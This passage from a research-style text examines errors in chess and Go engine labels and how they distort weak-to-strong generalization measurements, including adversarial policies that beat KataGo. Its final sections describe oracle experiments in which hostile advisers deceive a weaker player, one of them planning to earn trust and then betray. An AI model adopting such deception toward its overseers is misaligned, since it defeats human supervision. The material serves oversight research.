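
Even an exact table is correct only under the rules it assumes. In tournament chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The seven-piece tables that Lichess uses account for this rule, but the measure in its eight-piece tables does not, so some positions that count as wins there would be draws in a tournament. A researcher needs to give the student the same rules that the table follows.

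### Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish against the tables

Leela Chess Zero uses a neural network to propose promising moves and estimate the chance of winning. Its search then looks ahead in small steps called simulations, most of which go to moves that the network rates highly or that have done well so far. With no simulations, the engine plays the move the network rates highest.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on every three- and four-piece endgame position where the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slower win still counted as correct. They compared a fully trained network with an early version from the same training run. The table below totals the mistakes in six four-piece endings, about 20.6 million positions, using counts from Haque's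 (2021) thesis on the same experiments.

| Simulations per move | Mistakes, early network | Mistakes, fully trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,061,880 | 47,581 |
| 400 | 171,936 | 714 |
| 800 | 115,659 | 249 |
| 1,600 | 79,991 | 89 |

The fully trained network made a mistake in about one position in 430 without search, and in about one in 232,000 with 1,600 simulations. Search could not fully make up for a lack of training, since the early network made more mistakes with 1,600 simulations than the fully trained one did without search.

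Of the 89 mistakes that remained, 52 were in endings with one pawn on each side. Mistakes that survive a search also tend to be ones whose consequences appear many moves later. In queen-against-rook endings, 400 simulations corrected every mistake whose effect would have appeared within a few moves. Without search, the network did worst on positions whose distance from mate is unusual for that ending. Its training may have included few such positions, but the study did not check this.

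More search did not always help. In one position, the network's first choice was a winning pawn move, but with searches of up to 1,600 simulations the engine switched to a king move that only draws. It settled on the pawn move again after about 2,700 simulations.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines on endings with up to five pieces, mostly without search. Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47 percent of winning positions and 1.67 percent of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32 and 1.07 percent. The engines often had trouble with different endings. With a rook on each side, Stockfish missed 1.63 percent of the wins and Leela 0.23 percent. With queen and rook against a pawn, Stockfish missed 0.26 percent and Leela 1.14 percent. Both did badly with bishop and knight against a pawn, where Stockfish lost 7.5 percent of the drawn positions.

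These rates are much higher than the engines' rates in normal use. Sadmine and colleagues set Stockfish to a rating of 2850, well below its full strength. In the four cases they tried, even a 400-position search greatly reduced both engines' mistakes.

No comparable count of errors exists for positions with twenty or thirty pieces. The low error rates in four-piece endings are encouraging, but those endings require less search than any other part of chess.

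### Wrong scores and wrong moves

An engine's score can be wrong while its move is right. In chess, this often happens with fortresses, positions where one side is far behind in material but the other cannot break through. Datta's *CHESS#1244* describes a position composed by the physicist Roger Penrose in which Black has a huge material advantage but the board is completely blocked. Engines score it as winning for Black, yet an engine playing White finds the moves that hold the draw while still scoring White as losing.

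Engines would give a researcher a correct label for the best move in Penrose's position but a false label for which side is winning. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports the same mismatch in tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to check an AlphaZero-style program's predictions in every legal position. In many cases the program picked a winning move while predicting a loss.

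Fortresses also occur in real games. In April 2025, Stockfish scored a position against Leela as a practically certain win. According to The Spectator Australia, Leela then gave up its queen to reach a fortress that people can easily recognize, because White's queen and rooks had no way in. Stockfish still won the match overall.

Developers have had little reason to fix Stockfish's errors on fortresses. *generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that every change to Stockfish must pass a series of games between versions of the program. Fortresses are rare, and code to detect them has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. Stockfish may therefore keep scoring a fortress as winning until its search reaches the draw by the fifty-move rule. According to the post, a version that handles fortresses correctly but plays slightly worse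 overall would probably be fairly easy to build. A researcher who wants accurate labels might prefer that version, but the tests favor the one that wins more games.

Leela has a different weakness. It can miss a forced mate even after a long search, which can affect both its move and its score. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a position with a forced mate in five moves that Leela did not find after examining more than a million positions. In a composed puzzle from *Chess AI* (2021), it missed a forced mate after examining 60 million. Its network had given the correct first move a probability of 7.4 percent and another move 15.8 percent. The correct move involves a sacrifice by the side already behind, and its benefit appears only at the end of the line. The search therefore mostly examined other moves and gave the side with the forced mate a 5.9 percent chance of winning. Leela found the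 mate only after the researchers played the first move for it.

### Go endings with a known answer

Go has no equivalent of a tablebase, because the board fills up during play instead of emptying. Exact answers exist only in special cases, such as late endgames in which safe stones divide the board into separate small areas. A solver can then work out each area and combine the results to find the best move on the whole board.

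Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Their hardest problems were 22 endgame puzzles from a mathematics book, all of which White wins by half a point with perfect play. With its strong network and 100 visits per move (a visit is much like a simulation in Leela), KataGo found a correct move in about 74 percent of these puzzles. It found one in about 98 percent of 126 easier positions that arose as the solver played out some of the puzzles.

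Thinking time helped less than it had in chess. As the researchers raised the limit from 100 visits to 102,400, the strong network's success rate rose and then began to fall. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo never settled on that move, even with more than 200,000 visits, and instead alternated between three losing moves. It gave White a 30 to 34 percent chance of winning, although the correct figure was 100 percent.

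KataGo played out 120 of the easier positions as White against the solver, winning 109 and losing 11, although perfect play would have won them all. It can therefore make mistakes in the simplest phase of the game, even when no opponent is trying to exploit a known weakness. These results do not measure how often KataGo goes wrong in ordinary games, because the positions come from puzzles designed to be difficult, and with a half-point margin any mistake decides the game.

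### An adversary that amateurs can beat

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) searched for KataGo's mistakes by training an adversary program only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its internals, and it was trained with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

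The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, it still won 72 percent of 50 games. But human amateurs beat the adversary, so it was not a better Go player than KataGo.

These results do not fit on a single rating scale. By the Elo formula, a score of 97.3 percent puts the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, which is far above the best professionals, who are far above amateurs. KataGo's rating accurately describes its results against ordinary opponents but does not predict this kind of loss.

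The adversary exploits a mistake about which stones are safe. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often reversed that estimate only one move before the capture. A researcher who used KataGo's estimates to label positions from these games would therefore get many confident wrong labels.

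Other programs had the same weakness. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. Those rates are low partly because the adversary's search modeled its opponents as KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat several more leading programs.

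KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to analyze games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, which suggests experts can use an engine for years without noticing a serious mistake.

### Three attempts at a defense

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the engine's training games from ring positions. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network, even with the network limited to 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 percent of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

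Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's December 2023 network had received more than twice as much of the special training as the May version. A new adversary still beat it in 91 percent of games at 512 visits, though the adversary used only 6 percent as much computing power in training as the network did. This adversary used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and a rule against repeating an earlier board position stopped it from capturing one in return. A ring attack also won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

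In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training data. Another ring attack then won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits. The study did not test any later KataGo networks, so it is unclear whether the attacks would work as well on them.

The second defense made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness. The researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The resulting network beat most of the attacks it had practiced against, but the last adversary won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, won 81 percent at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.

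The third defense used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its reading of the board from small neighboring patches, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might lead it to misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. An adversary adapted to it won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5 percent at 512 visits.

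The convolutional design is therefore not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, though they do not rule out a more general problem with deep learning. A program that practices only against itself may seldom meet positions that expose a mistake, because its opponent makes the same mistake and does not exploit it.

### Rare errors and labels

An engine can be right on almost all ordinary positions and still be badly wrong on a few. If one in 100,000 positions from ordinary Go games contained a dangerous ring and KataGo misjudged 90 percent of them, rings would cause about one wrong label in 111,000. A random test set of 5,000 positions would then have only about a 4 percent chance of containing such a label, which is too small to matter for most experiments.

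The adversary's win rate doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, because one serious mistake is enough to lose a game and the adversary searched specifically for positions where KataGo makes one. A student that never sees the engine's answers can't learn where the engine fails in this way. The risk is greater if researchers reward a model for agreeing with an engine or beating it, because training could then lead the model toward the engine's mistakes, as it did for the adversary.

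To find positions past human ability, researchers would look for ones where an engine and strong players disagree, which can also concentrate the engine's rare errors. Suppose that in a million positions the players are wrong in 20,000 and the engine is wrong in 1,000, with no overlap. They then disagree in 21,000 positions, and the engine is wrong in about 4.8 percent of those, compared with 0.1 percent of the full million. Fortresses are likely to be among these disagreements, because people can often recognize them when an engine cannot.

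Checking labels against a second engine helps only if the two engines make different mistakes. If each is wrong in one position in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about one in a million. If half of the first engine's errors are also the second's, both will be wrong in one in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. In the Go results, programs from separate projects had the same weakness, and so did a program with a different kind of network. The programs with public designs had all learned in broadly the same way, from self-play guided by search, and the commercial programs whose designs are not public probably had too. Their agreement on a ring position would be almost no evidence that the label was right.

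Two networks from the same project can be even more closely related. Leela's developers train some of its strongest chess networks on games played by earlier ones, so mistakes in those games may carry over to the later networks.

Agreement between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero is stronger evidence because they search in different ways. *Impartial Games* notes that a traditional chess search would typically find, almost instantly, the mate in five that Leela missed, and Leela found the fortress that Stockfish had scored as a win. Both engines can still be wrong about the same position. Datta writes that every engine gives the wrong score on Penrose's blocked position.

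## What label errors do to a result, and how to look for them

A few wrong engine labels in a test set have little effect on the performance gap recovered (PGR) if the errors are unrelated to the tested models' answers, but they can change it a great deal if a model makes the same mistakes as the engine.

### Wrong labels unrelated to the models' answers

Suppose that each test item offers two moves and the engine's label names one of them as better. Let *a* be the share of items that a model truly answers correctly, and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. The model earns a mark where both it and the label are right. It also earns one where both are wrong, because with only two moves on offer it has then picked the same one as the engine. If the engine's errors fall on items without regard to the model's answers, then

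measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *a* + *e*(1 − 2*a*)

With 5 percent wrong labels, a model with a true accuracy of 90 percent measures 86 percent, and one with a true accuracy of 70 percent measures 68. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 18. In general, the difference between any two models becomes

(*a*₁ − *a*₂)(1 − 2*e*)

PGR divides one such difference by another, so the factor (1 − 2*e*) cancels and PGR does not change. PGR also stays about the same when a model may write any legal move. The model's mistakes then rarely match the engine's, so its measured accuracy is about *a*(1 − *e*), and the factor (1 − *e*) cancels.

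A researcher who knows *e* can also work back to the true accuracy:

*a* = (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the general version, the Rogan–Gladen correction, for estimating how much content breaks a platform's rules when a language model labels it. If the labeler's error rates are known, the correction removes the bias exactly.

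Wrong labels also add less random noise to a comparison between models than their number suggests, because every model is scored against the same wrong labels. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on how the running time and memory use of code grow with its input, includes a simulation that corrupted 15 percent of the labels in each of 400 runs and compared 45 pairs of models. Assuming that each model had its own independent label errors would have overstated the uncertainty in the gap between two models by two to three times.

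### Wrong labels that a model repeats

Suppose that on 1,000 items strong players give 700 truly correct answers, the student 800 and the strong ceiling 900. The true PGR is then 100/200, or 0.50. The engine's labels are wrong on 50 items. The table gives the scores a researcher would measure with these labels.

| Relation to the 50 wrong labels | Players | Student | Ceiling | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
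| Unrelated to any model's answers | 680 | 770 | 860 | 0.50 |
| Ceiling repeats all 50 errors | 680 | 770 | 950 | 0.33 |
| Student repeats all 50 errors | 680 | 850 | 860 | 0.94 |
| Student and ceiling both repeat them | 680 | 850 | 950 | 0.63 |
| Student is right on all 50 items | 680 | 750 | 860 | 0.39 |
| Players and student are right, ceiling repeats the errors | 650 | 750 | 950 | 0.33 |

A ceiling that repeats every error keeps its 900 deserved marks and gains 50 undeserved ones. A student that is right on all 50 items loses 50 marks that it deserved. If *q* is the share of the mislabeled items that a model truly answers correctly, its score follows from

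measured accuracy = *a* + *e*(1 − 2*q*)

Label errors are unrelated to the model in the special case where *q* equals *a*. The correction for known error rates assumes this and fails otherwise. For the ceiling's 950 marks, it gives (0.95 − 0.05)/0.9 = 1, a perfect score, although the ceiling is wrong on 100 items.

An error rate of 5 percent is plausible if researchers fill the test with positions where an engine and strong players disagree, because the engine's mistakes are concentrated there. The rate would be far lower in an ordinary sample. A model's measured accuracy can be off by at most *e*, so with one wrong label in 1,000, PGR in this example would stay within 0.01 of its true value. If 20 items separated the players from the ceiling instead of 200, that one label could move PGR by 0.1.

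The weak supervisor can also share the engine's errors. If a weakened copy of the engine supplied the training labels instead of the players, it might repeat all 50 mistakes and get a measured score of 750. With the student and ceiling scores unchanged from the first row, PGR would then fall to 20/110, or 0.18.

### Why a model would learn the engine's mistakes

The strong ceiling is the most likely to repeat the engine's errors, because it trains on the engine's labels. It learns little from random errors, but it can learn systematic ones as easily as good play. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) summarizes theoretical work showing that a student inherits its teacher's errors in the part of the problem that both represent in the same way, and that the errors weaken elsewhere. If an engine misjudges a fortress because one side has more pieces, a student can probably inherit the error, since any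 competent chess model represents how many pieces each side has.

Fortresses could well produce the result in the last row of the table. Strong players often recognize them, so a student trained on the players' labels could learn to do so, while a ceiling model trained on the engine's labels would learn to miss them.

Complete copying is an extreme case. If the ceiling repeated 25 of the errors and got the other 25 items right, its measured score would be 900 and PGR would be 0.41. Training can also discourage copying. Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss to the training objective, which encourages a student to make confident predictions even when they contradict its supervisor. The students then repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. The same loss might help a ceiling resist an engine's errors, although that experiment used labels from weak models.

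The student never sees the engine's labels in training, but it may have picked up the engine's errors from published analysis before then. These errors matter more than the ones the ceiling copies, because they raise PGR and make weak supervision look better than it is, so researchers may trust a method that does not work. Errors the ceiling copies lower PGR, which may lead researchers to discard a useful method.

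*TamilEOT* (2026) is a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil telephone call has finished a turn. Its developers estimate that 97.1 percent of its test labels are right, so a model that scored well above that figure would have to be agreeing with labeling errors. This warning sign would miss the copying in the table, where 95 percent of the labels are right and a ceiling that repeats every error has a measured score of 950, the same as a perfect model.

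### Errors gather among the hardest items

A common way to build a hard test is to keep the items that existing models get wrong. But a model's correct answer is also marked wrong when the label is wrong, so the filter keeps mislabeled items along with hard ones.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labeled by the objects in them. Two separate groups have relabeled its 50,000 validation images, so Guo could count the errors that a filter lets through. By the newer relabeling, 11.1 percent of the original labels are wrong, and the share is 28 percent among images that one standard classifier misses. The 66 classifiers in Guo's main group all missed the same 1,892 images, and 61 percent of those with a clear annotation were mislabeled. Each time a stricter filter halves the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels among them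 rises by a factor of about 1.4.

The relation behind these figures is

error rate among kept items = overall error rate × (share of mislabeled items kept / share of all items kept)

By this formula, about a fifth of the mislabeled images survived all 66 classifiers, compared with fewer than 2 percent of the correctly labeled ones. Only 11 percent of the survivors were what such a filter is supposed to find, correctly labeled pictures of a single object that no model could identify.

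Before filtering, engine labels have a much lower error rate than ImageNet's. If one label in 1,000 were wrong and the survival rates were the same as ImageNet's, about one label in 80 would be wrong in the filtered set. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, if the student repeated all of those errors, its measured PGR would rise from 0.50 to about 0.60. But the survival rates could be quite different in chess, where no one seems to have made a comparable measurement.

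Filtering does not always leave a benchmark full of errors. ImageNet-A was built from images that a classifier missed, from which annotators selected clear pictures of one object. Guo estimates that 10 percent of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. People cannot check chess positions past their own ability in this way. Still, Guo found that the strictest filter picks out wrong labels about as well as a standard method, ranking images by how little confidence the classifiers have in the label. Positions that every strong model "misses" are therefore a good place to start looking for an engine's mistakes.

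### Looking for contradictions

Software testers face a similar problem when they can't work out a program's correct output. One answer is metamorphic testing, which runs the program on related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. *Metamorphic Testing*, by Segura, Towey and colleagues, presents it as a way to know that a program is buggy without knowing its correct output. *Metamorphic Testing of Constraint Solvers* applies the idea to Minion, a solver whose earlier test suite of 312 cases relied on hand-derived answers.

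Fluri and colleagues turned this into a framework for superhuman models. Suppose people can check two relations, *P* and *Q*, and whenever inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, … satisfy *P*, their true answers must satisfy *Q*. If a model's answers to such inputs violate *Q*, at least one of the answers is wrong. In chess, *P* could be that two boards are the same position with the colors exchanged, and *Q* that both deserve the same score.

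They tested the engine Leela Chess Zero with four rules:

- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, the position should have the same score before and after it.
- **Recommended moves.** The score should stay about the same after the move that the engine itself considers best.
- **Mirroring.** Exchanging the two sides' pieces and the player to move should not change the score.
- **Board transformations.** Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the score.

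For the last rule they generated 200,000 boards with eight pieces each. For each other rule they took 400,000 middle-game positions from master games. Leela searched 400 positions per evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. Its scores run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 separates an even position from one where the player expects to score three points in four games. The table gives the percentage of positions whose scores differed by more than each amount.

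| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Recommended moves | 19.5 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Forced moves | 6.3 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Mirroring | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0 |

Large contradictions were rare, but 0.09 percent of 200,000 boards is still about 180. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning. After the move, it put that chance at zero, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

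More search reduced contradictions only modestly. When Fluri and colleagues raised the search limit eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 positions, the number of contradictions on recommended moves fell 3- to 6.6-fold, depending on how large a contradiction had to be to count. They found that on a log-log plot, the number of failures falls almost in a straight line as search increases. If that trend continued, a hundredfold cut in contradictions above the low threshold of 0.05 would take about 6,000 times as much search.

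Random sampling is also inefficient for finding the worst cases. The team replaced it with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the boards that produced the largest contradictions. With Leela at 1,600 positions per evaluation and 50,000 boards examined by each method, the algorithm found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling. It found fewer small ones, with 8.9 percent of its boards above 0.05, compared with 15 percent for random sampling. The algorithm is good at showing that serious errors exist, but like the adversary trained against KataGo, it cannot show how common they are in ordinary positions.

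### What contradictions reveal about labels

A contradiction does not always mean a wrong label. A change in evaluation from +0.30 to +0.36 leaves the same side ahead and may leave the same move best. A change that small can matter in close decisions, where strong players are most likely to disagree with an engine.

Stockfish's contradictions come partly from where its search stops. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier study that had reported many contradictions in Stockfish at depth 10 on a collection that included random positions, and got the same results under the same conditions. On 21,000 positions from real games searched to depth 20, though, contradictions between a board and its reflection almost disappeared once the tolerance exceeded 0.3 pawns. In a sample of 200 realistic positions searched much more deeply,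 every contradiction eventually vanished.

Before that point, a contradiction can appear at one depth and disappear at the next. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish's scores for the board and its mirror image agreed at depths 19 and 21. At depth 20 it gave White +0.66 on the original board and the equivalent of +2.17 on the mirror image. Much of the difference comes from the order in which the program examines legal moves, which changes when the board is reflected. At depth 10, matching the order removed over 95 percent of the differences in random positions and about 64 percent in positions from real games.

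Martin and colleagues call this a feature of the search and see no need to fix it. That is reasonable for a program built to win games, but a researcher who labels positions from a shallow search could get some labels that depend on the order in which the program lists its moves. Discarding close decisions and searching more deeply are therefore worth the lost positions and extra computation.

A consistent engine can still be wrong, and tests that Fluri and colleagues ran on Stockfish suggest that consistency is a poor measure of strength. They adjusted the search limits to make two versions of the program equally strong. The version with an older, handwritten evaluation function contradicted itself less often on most checks than the one with a neural network, probably because it searched many more positions.

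In some fields consistency does track accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) finds a strong correlation between how well language models predict events and how consistent their probabilities are, although some checks are more informative than others. Such checks may help to rank forecasters before the events happen, but they do not measure how often the best forecaster is wrong.

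For a test of generalization, the errors that consistency checks miss are more worrying than the ones they catch. Contradictions caused by move order are close to random, so a model can hardly learn them, and they should leave PGR roughly unchanged. But an engine that misjudges a fortress will probably misjudge its mirror image in the same way, so the error passes the check and a ceiling model can learn it.

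### Deeper search, a second engine and exact results

**Deeper search** corrects mistakes that come from stopping too early, and it requires no new tools. Lichess used it to make its puzzles, re-analyzing interesting positions from 600 million games with a limit of 40 million positions each. That is about 500 times the search Fluri and colleagues used to test the neural version of Stockfish. But an engine searches some lines more than others, so the extra search can go to the wrong ones. *Chess AI* reports that in the composed puzzle where Leela missed a forced mate, 92.5 percent of the 60 million positions it examined followed from a single wrong move.

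**A second engine** can reveal mistakes that the first makes alone. On a two-choice item, two engines that disagree cannot both be right, so

disagreement rate = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*b*

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the engines' error rates and *b* is the share of items that both get wrong. Researchers can observe the disagreement rate but not *b*. Suppose each engine is wrong on 50 of 1,000 items, and they share 40 of those errors. They disagree on 20 items. Discarding these leaves 40 wrong labels among 980, so the error rate falls only from 5 percent to 4.1 percent.

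Leela and Stockfish are less independent checks on each other than their different search methods suggest. Since version 14, released in 2021, Stockfish has used a network trained partly on billions of positions that Leela evaluated. Stockfish 18's developers can train on more than 100 billion positions of Leela's data, and a strong Leela network rescored all of the hundreds of billions of training positions for Stockfish 19. An error in Leela's evaluations may therefore appear in both engines. Stockfish's search can still correct some of these errors, and its developers say that version 18 evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions.

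Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both err, they often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as capability rises. Researchers who used a panel of strong language models as the oracle could easily overestimate how strongly the panel's agreement supports a label.

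Of these methods, only checking against **exact results** can expose an error shared by every engine. A researcher could compare a sample of an engine's labels with tablebases and, for short forced mates, with certificates. If 3,000 random items contained no errors, the true error rate would probably be below one in 1,000, because at that rate an error-free sample would occur only about 5 percent of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05).

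That figure holds only for the kind of item in the sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* points out that error rates from a convenient validation set can mislead if errors are more common in harder cases. Its remedy is to draw the validation items by the same random procedure as the main set. In chess, tablebases cannot be used this way because they do not cover positions with twenty pieces.

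Exact results can still help to calibrate a comparison of two engines. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) uses this approach for images. It takes two models whose errors are largely unrelated and looks at the images where both give the same answer. It first measures how often that shared answer is wrong on carefully relabeled images. It then measures how much more often the shared answer contradicts the labels of benchmarks derived from ImageNet, and treats the excess as a lower bound on those benchmarks' errors. In chess, researchers could use tablebase endings to measure how often two engines agree on a wrong answer, but they would have to assume that the rate is similar in middle-game positions, which is doubtful.

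| Method | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Scores that change between equivalent positions | Mistakes the engine makes in every version of a position |
| Deeper search | Mistakes caused by stopping too early | Mistakes that misdirect the search |
| Second engine | Mistakes that only one engine makes | Mistakes that both engines make |
| Exact results | Any mistake where a table or proof applies | Mistakes in all other positions |

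### Which labels to check first

None of these methods can confirm that every label is correct. To keep label errors from distorting PGR, though, researchers only need to recheck the items on which the players, the student and the ceiling don't all choose the same move. They can do this with a long search and a second engine. When all three choose the same move, correcting the label raises or lowers their scores equally, which leaves PGR unchanged.

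They need to recheck all of these items, or a random sample of them. Checking only the items the student was marked wrong on would reveal label errors that lowered its score but none that raised it. The checkers will also make mistakes. *TamilEOT* compared one person's labels for 197 clips with those of seven automatic labelers, and three of the person's labels turned out to be wrong.

If some labels remain in doubt, researchers can report a range for PGR. For the measured scores of 680, 770 and 860 in the first row of the table, if 10 labels might be wrong, the true PGR could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.61 in the worst case. With 50 in doubt, the range runs from slightly below 0 to slightly above 1.

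## Whether people can judge advice from stronger players

A person who cannot find the best answer may still recognize good advice, and many plans for supervising superhuman models depend on that ability. Chess can test this ability directly. A weaker player hears suggestions from stronger players, some of whom may want the weaker player to lose, and decides which to follow. Researchers can then score each decision with an engine, or use the game's result to judge whether the decisions were good enough overall.

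The two ways of scoring, by correct choices and by results, can disagree because an engine's best move may be bad for a club player who cannot find the moves that must follow it. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) compared advising the best chess move with advising the move that had the best expected result if the player then continued as people usually do. When the adviser could step in only a limited number of times, the second kind of advice worked better, particularly for players of low and middle strength. An engine would mark some of those useful suggestions as mistakes, so researchers have to decide in advance whether to measure correct choices or better results.

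### Friendly and hostile advisers

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues proposed the version with hostile advisers in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2021). They call the advisers "oracles", after the idea of a powerful AI system that is confined to answering questions. The word has a different meaning in "oracle label". A random draw gives the player either a friendly adviser, whose goal is for the player to win, or a hostile one, whose goal is for the player to lose. Both are much stronger than the player, who knows the odds of the draw but not its outcome.

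Suppose that a player scores 0.5 per game without advice, 0.95 by always obeying a friendly adviser and 0.05 by always obeying a hostile one. If *p* is the probability that the adviser is friendly, a player who always obeys scores on average

0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

which is better than 0.5 only if *p* is above one half. A player who can sometimes tell good advice from bad gains by listening even when *p* is lower. Miller and colleagues want to find the point at which a well-trained player stops listening altogether. They would consider it worse news if the player ignored every adviser with less than a 40 percent chance of being friendly than if the player did so only below 20 percent.

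The researchers would first train four programs using AlphaZero's training method: the player, the two advisers and the opponent. The opponent would be trained separately, without information about the advisers, because people's first questions to a powerful AI system would probably be about the natural world, which does not adapt to the advice. People could take the player's place later. The player would choose a move before receiving advice, and could then only keep that move or switch to a suggested one, so the researchers could see whether the advice had any effect. Nearly lost positions would reveal little, because a player who expects to lose anyway has little reason to reject a suggestion.

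The hostile adviser has to suggest moves that look good but fail several moves later, because an obviously bad suggestion would give it away. To do this, it needs to know how people judge positions. The friendly adviser has to earn the player's trust even though the best moves can look strange to people and a hostile adviser can imitate anything it says. It may therefore do better to suggest weaker moves whose purpose the player can understand.

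Miller and colleagues use a game with doors to show when trust is possible. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. The player opens two doors and hears a suggestion before each. If friendly advisers are common enough, a friendly one will point to the great prize first, and a player who finds it there can trust the second suggestion. A hostile adviser would never give away the great prize to gain trust, because misleading the player about the second door could not make up for that loss.

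The game could also include a door with a trap that works only if the player opens it second, and that loses the player far more than the great prize is worth. The hostile adviser can then lead the player to the prize first and the trap second, and the player still ends up worse off. The friendly adviser therefore can't set itself apart in the first round. Chess resembles this version of the game, because one blunder can lose more than twenty good moves have gained.

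### Two games with lying advisers

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, suggested testing whether a player would still improve by consulting three human experts if two of them were lying. He wanted to know whether people could leave research on AI safety to AI systems whose answers they cannot trust.

*Deception Chess* describes the first game. Its organizer, who posts under the name Zane, was also one of the three advisers. The player, Alex, was rated roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers about 1500 to 1600. A random draw made Zane the honest adviser and the other two liars, and each learned only their own role. The opponent was a chess program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. By the Elo formula, Alex alone would have averaged about 0.09 points per game against it, and an adviser alone about 0.85. The four discussed the moves in a chat for about two and a half hours,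 and Alex won.

Afterward he thought there was a 70 percent chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. He had won without knowing whom to trust, because he judged the moves instead of the people. He took agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good, and he avoided positions that looked risky even when most of the advisers recommended them. He also found it much easier to evaluate a suggested move than to think of one.

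The liar whom Alex trusted had planned to give good advice for most of the game and betray him near the end, much as a hostile adviser would in the game with the trap. But the program played worse than the liar expected and collapsed before he had done any real damage. His largest effect on the game was accidental. When the honest adviser recommended a queen move at move 21, the liar invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex played something else. An engine later showed that the worry was justified and that the queen move might have lost the game.

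Late in the game, the honest adviser suggested a sacrifice that he believed would win, but the others found it too suspicious to accept. Miller and colleagues had predicted this kind of problem. The adviser wondered afterward whether he should have kept such moves to himself, though he thought that being less than honest to help someone was a risky policy.

In the second game, the player, Max, was new to chess. He again had one honest adviser and two liars, all rated about 1900 on chess.com. His opponent was a weaker program with an official rating of 1400, which Zane considered inflated. Max lost. At move 22, a liar told him to capture a rook with his knight. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, but time was short, so Max took the rook and lost his queen on the next move. After the game, he was sure that the adviser who suggested the capture had been lying. He had not understood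 that there were two liars, but once he knew, he named the other one with 90 percent confidence.

Alex misjudged his advisers but won, while Max lost but identified the liars after the game. An experiment that records only who won, or only how well players judged their advisers, would therefore miss part of the result. The two cases don't support any further comparison because the players, advisers and opponents were all different.

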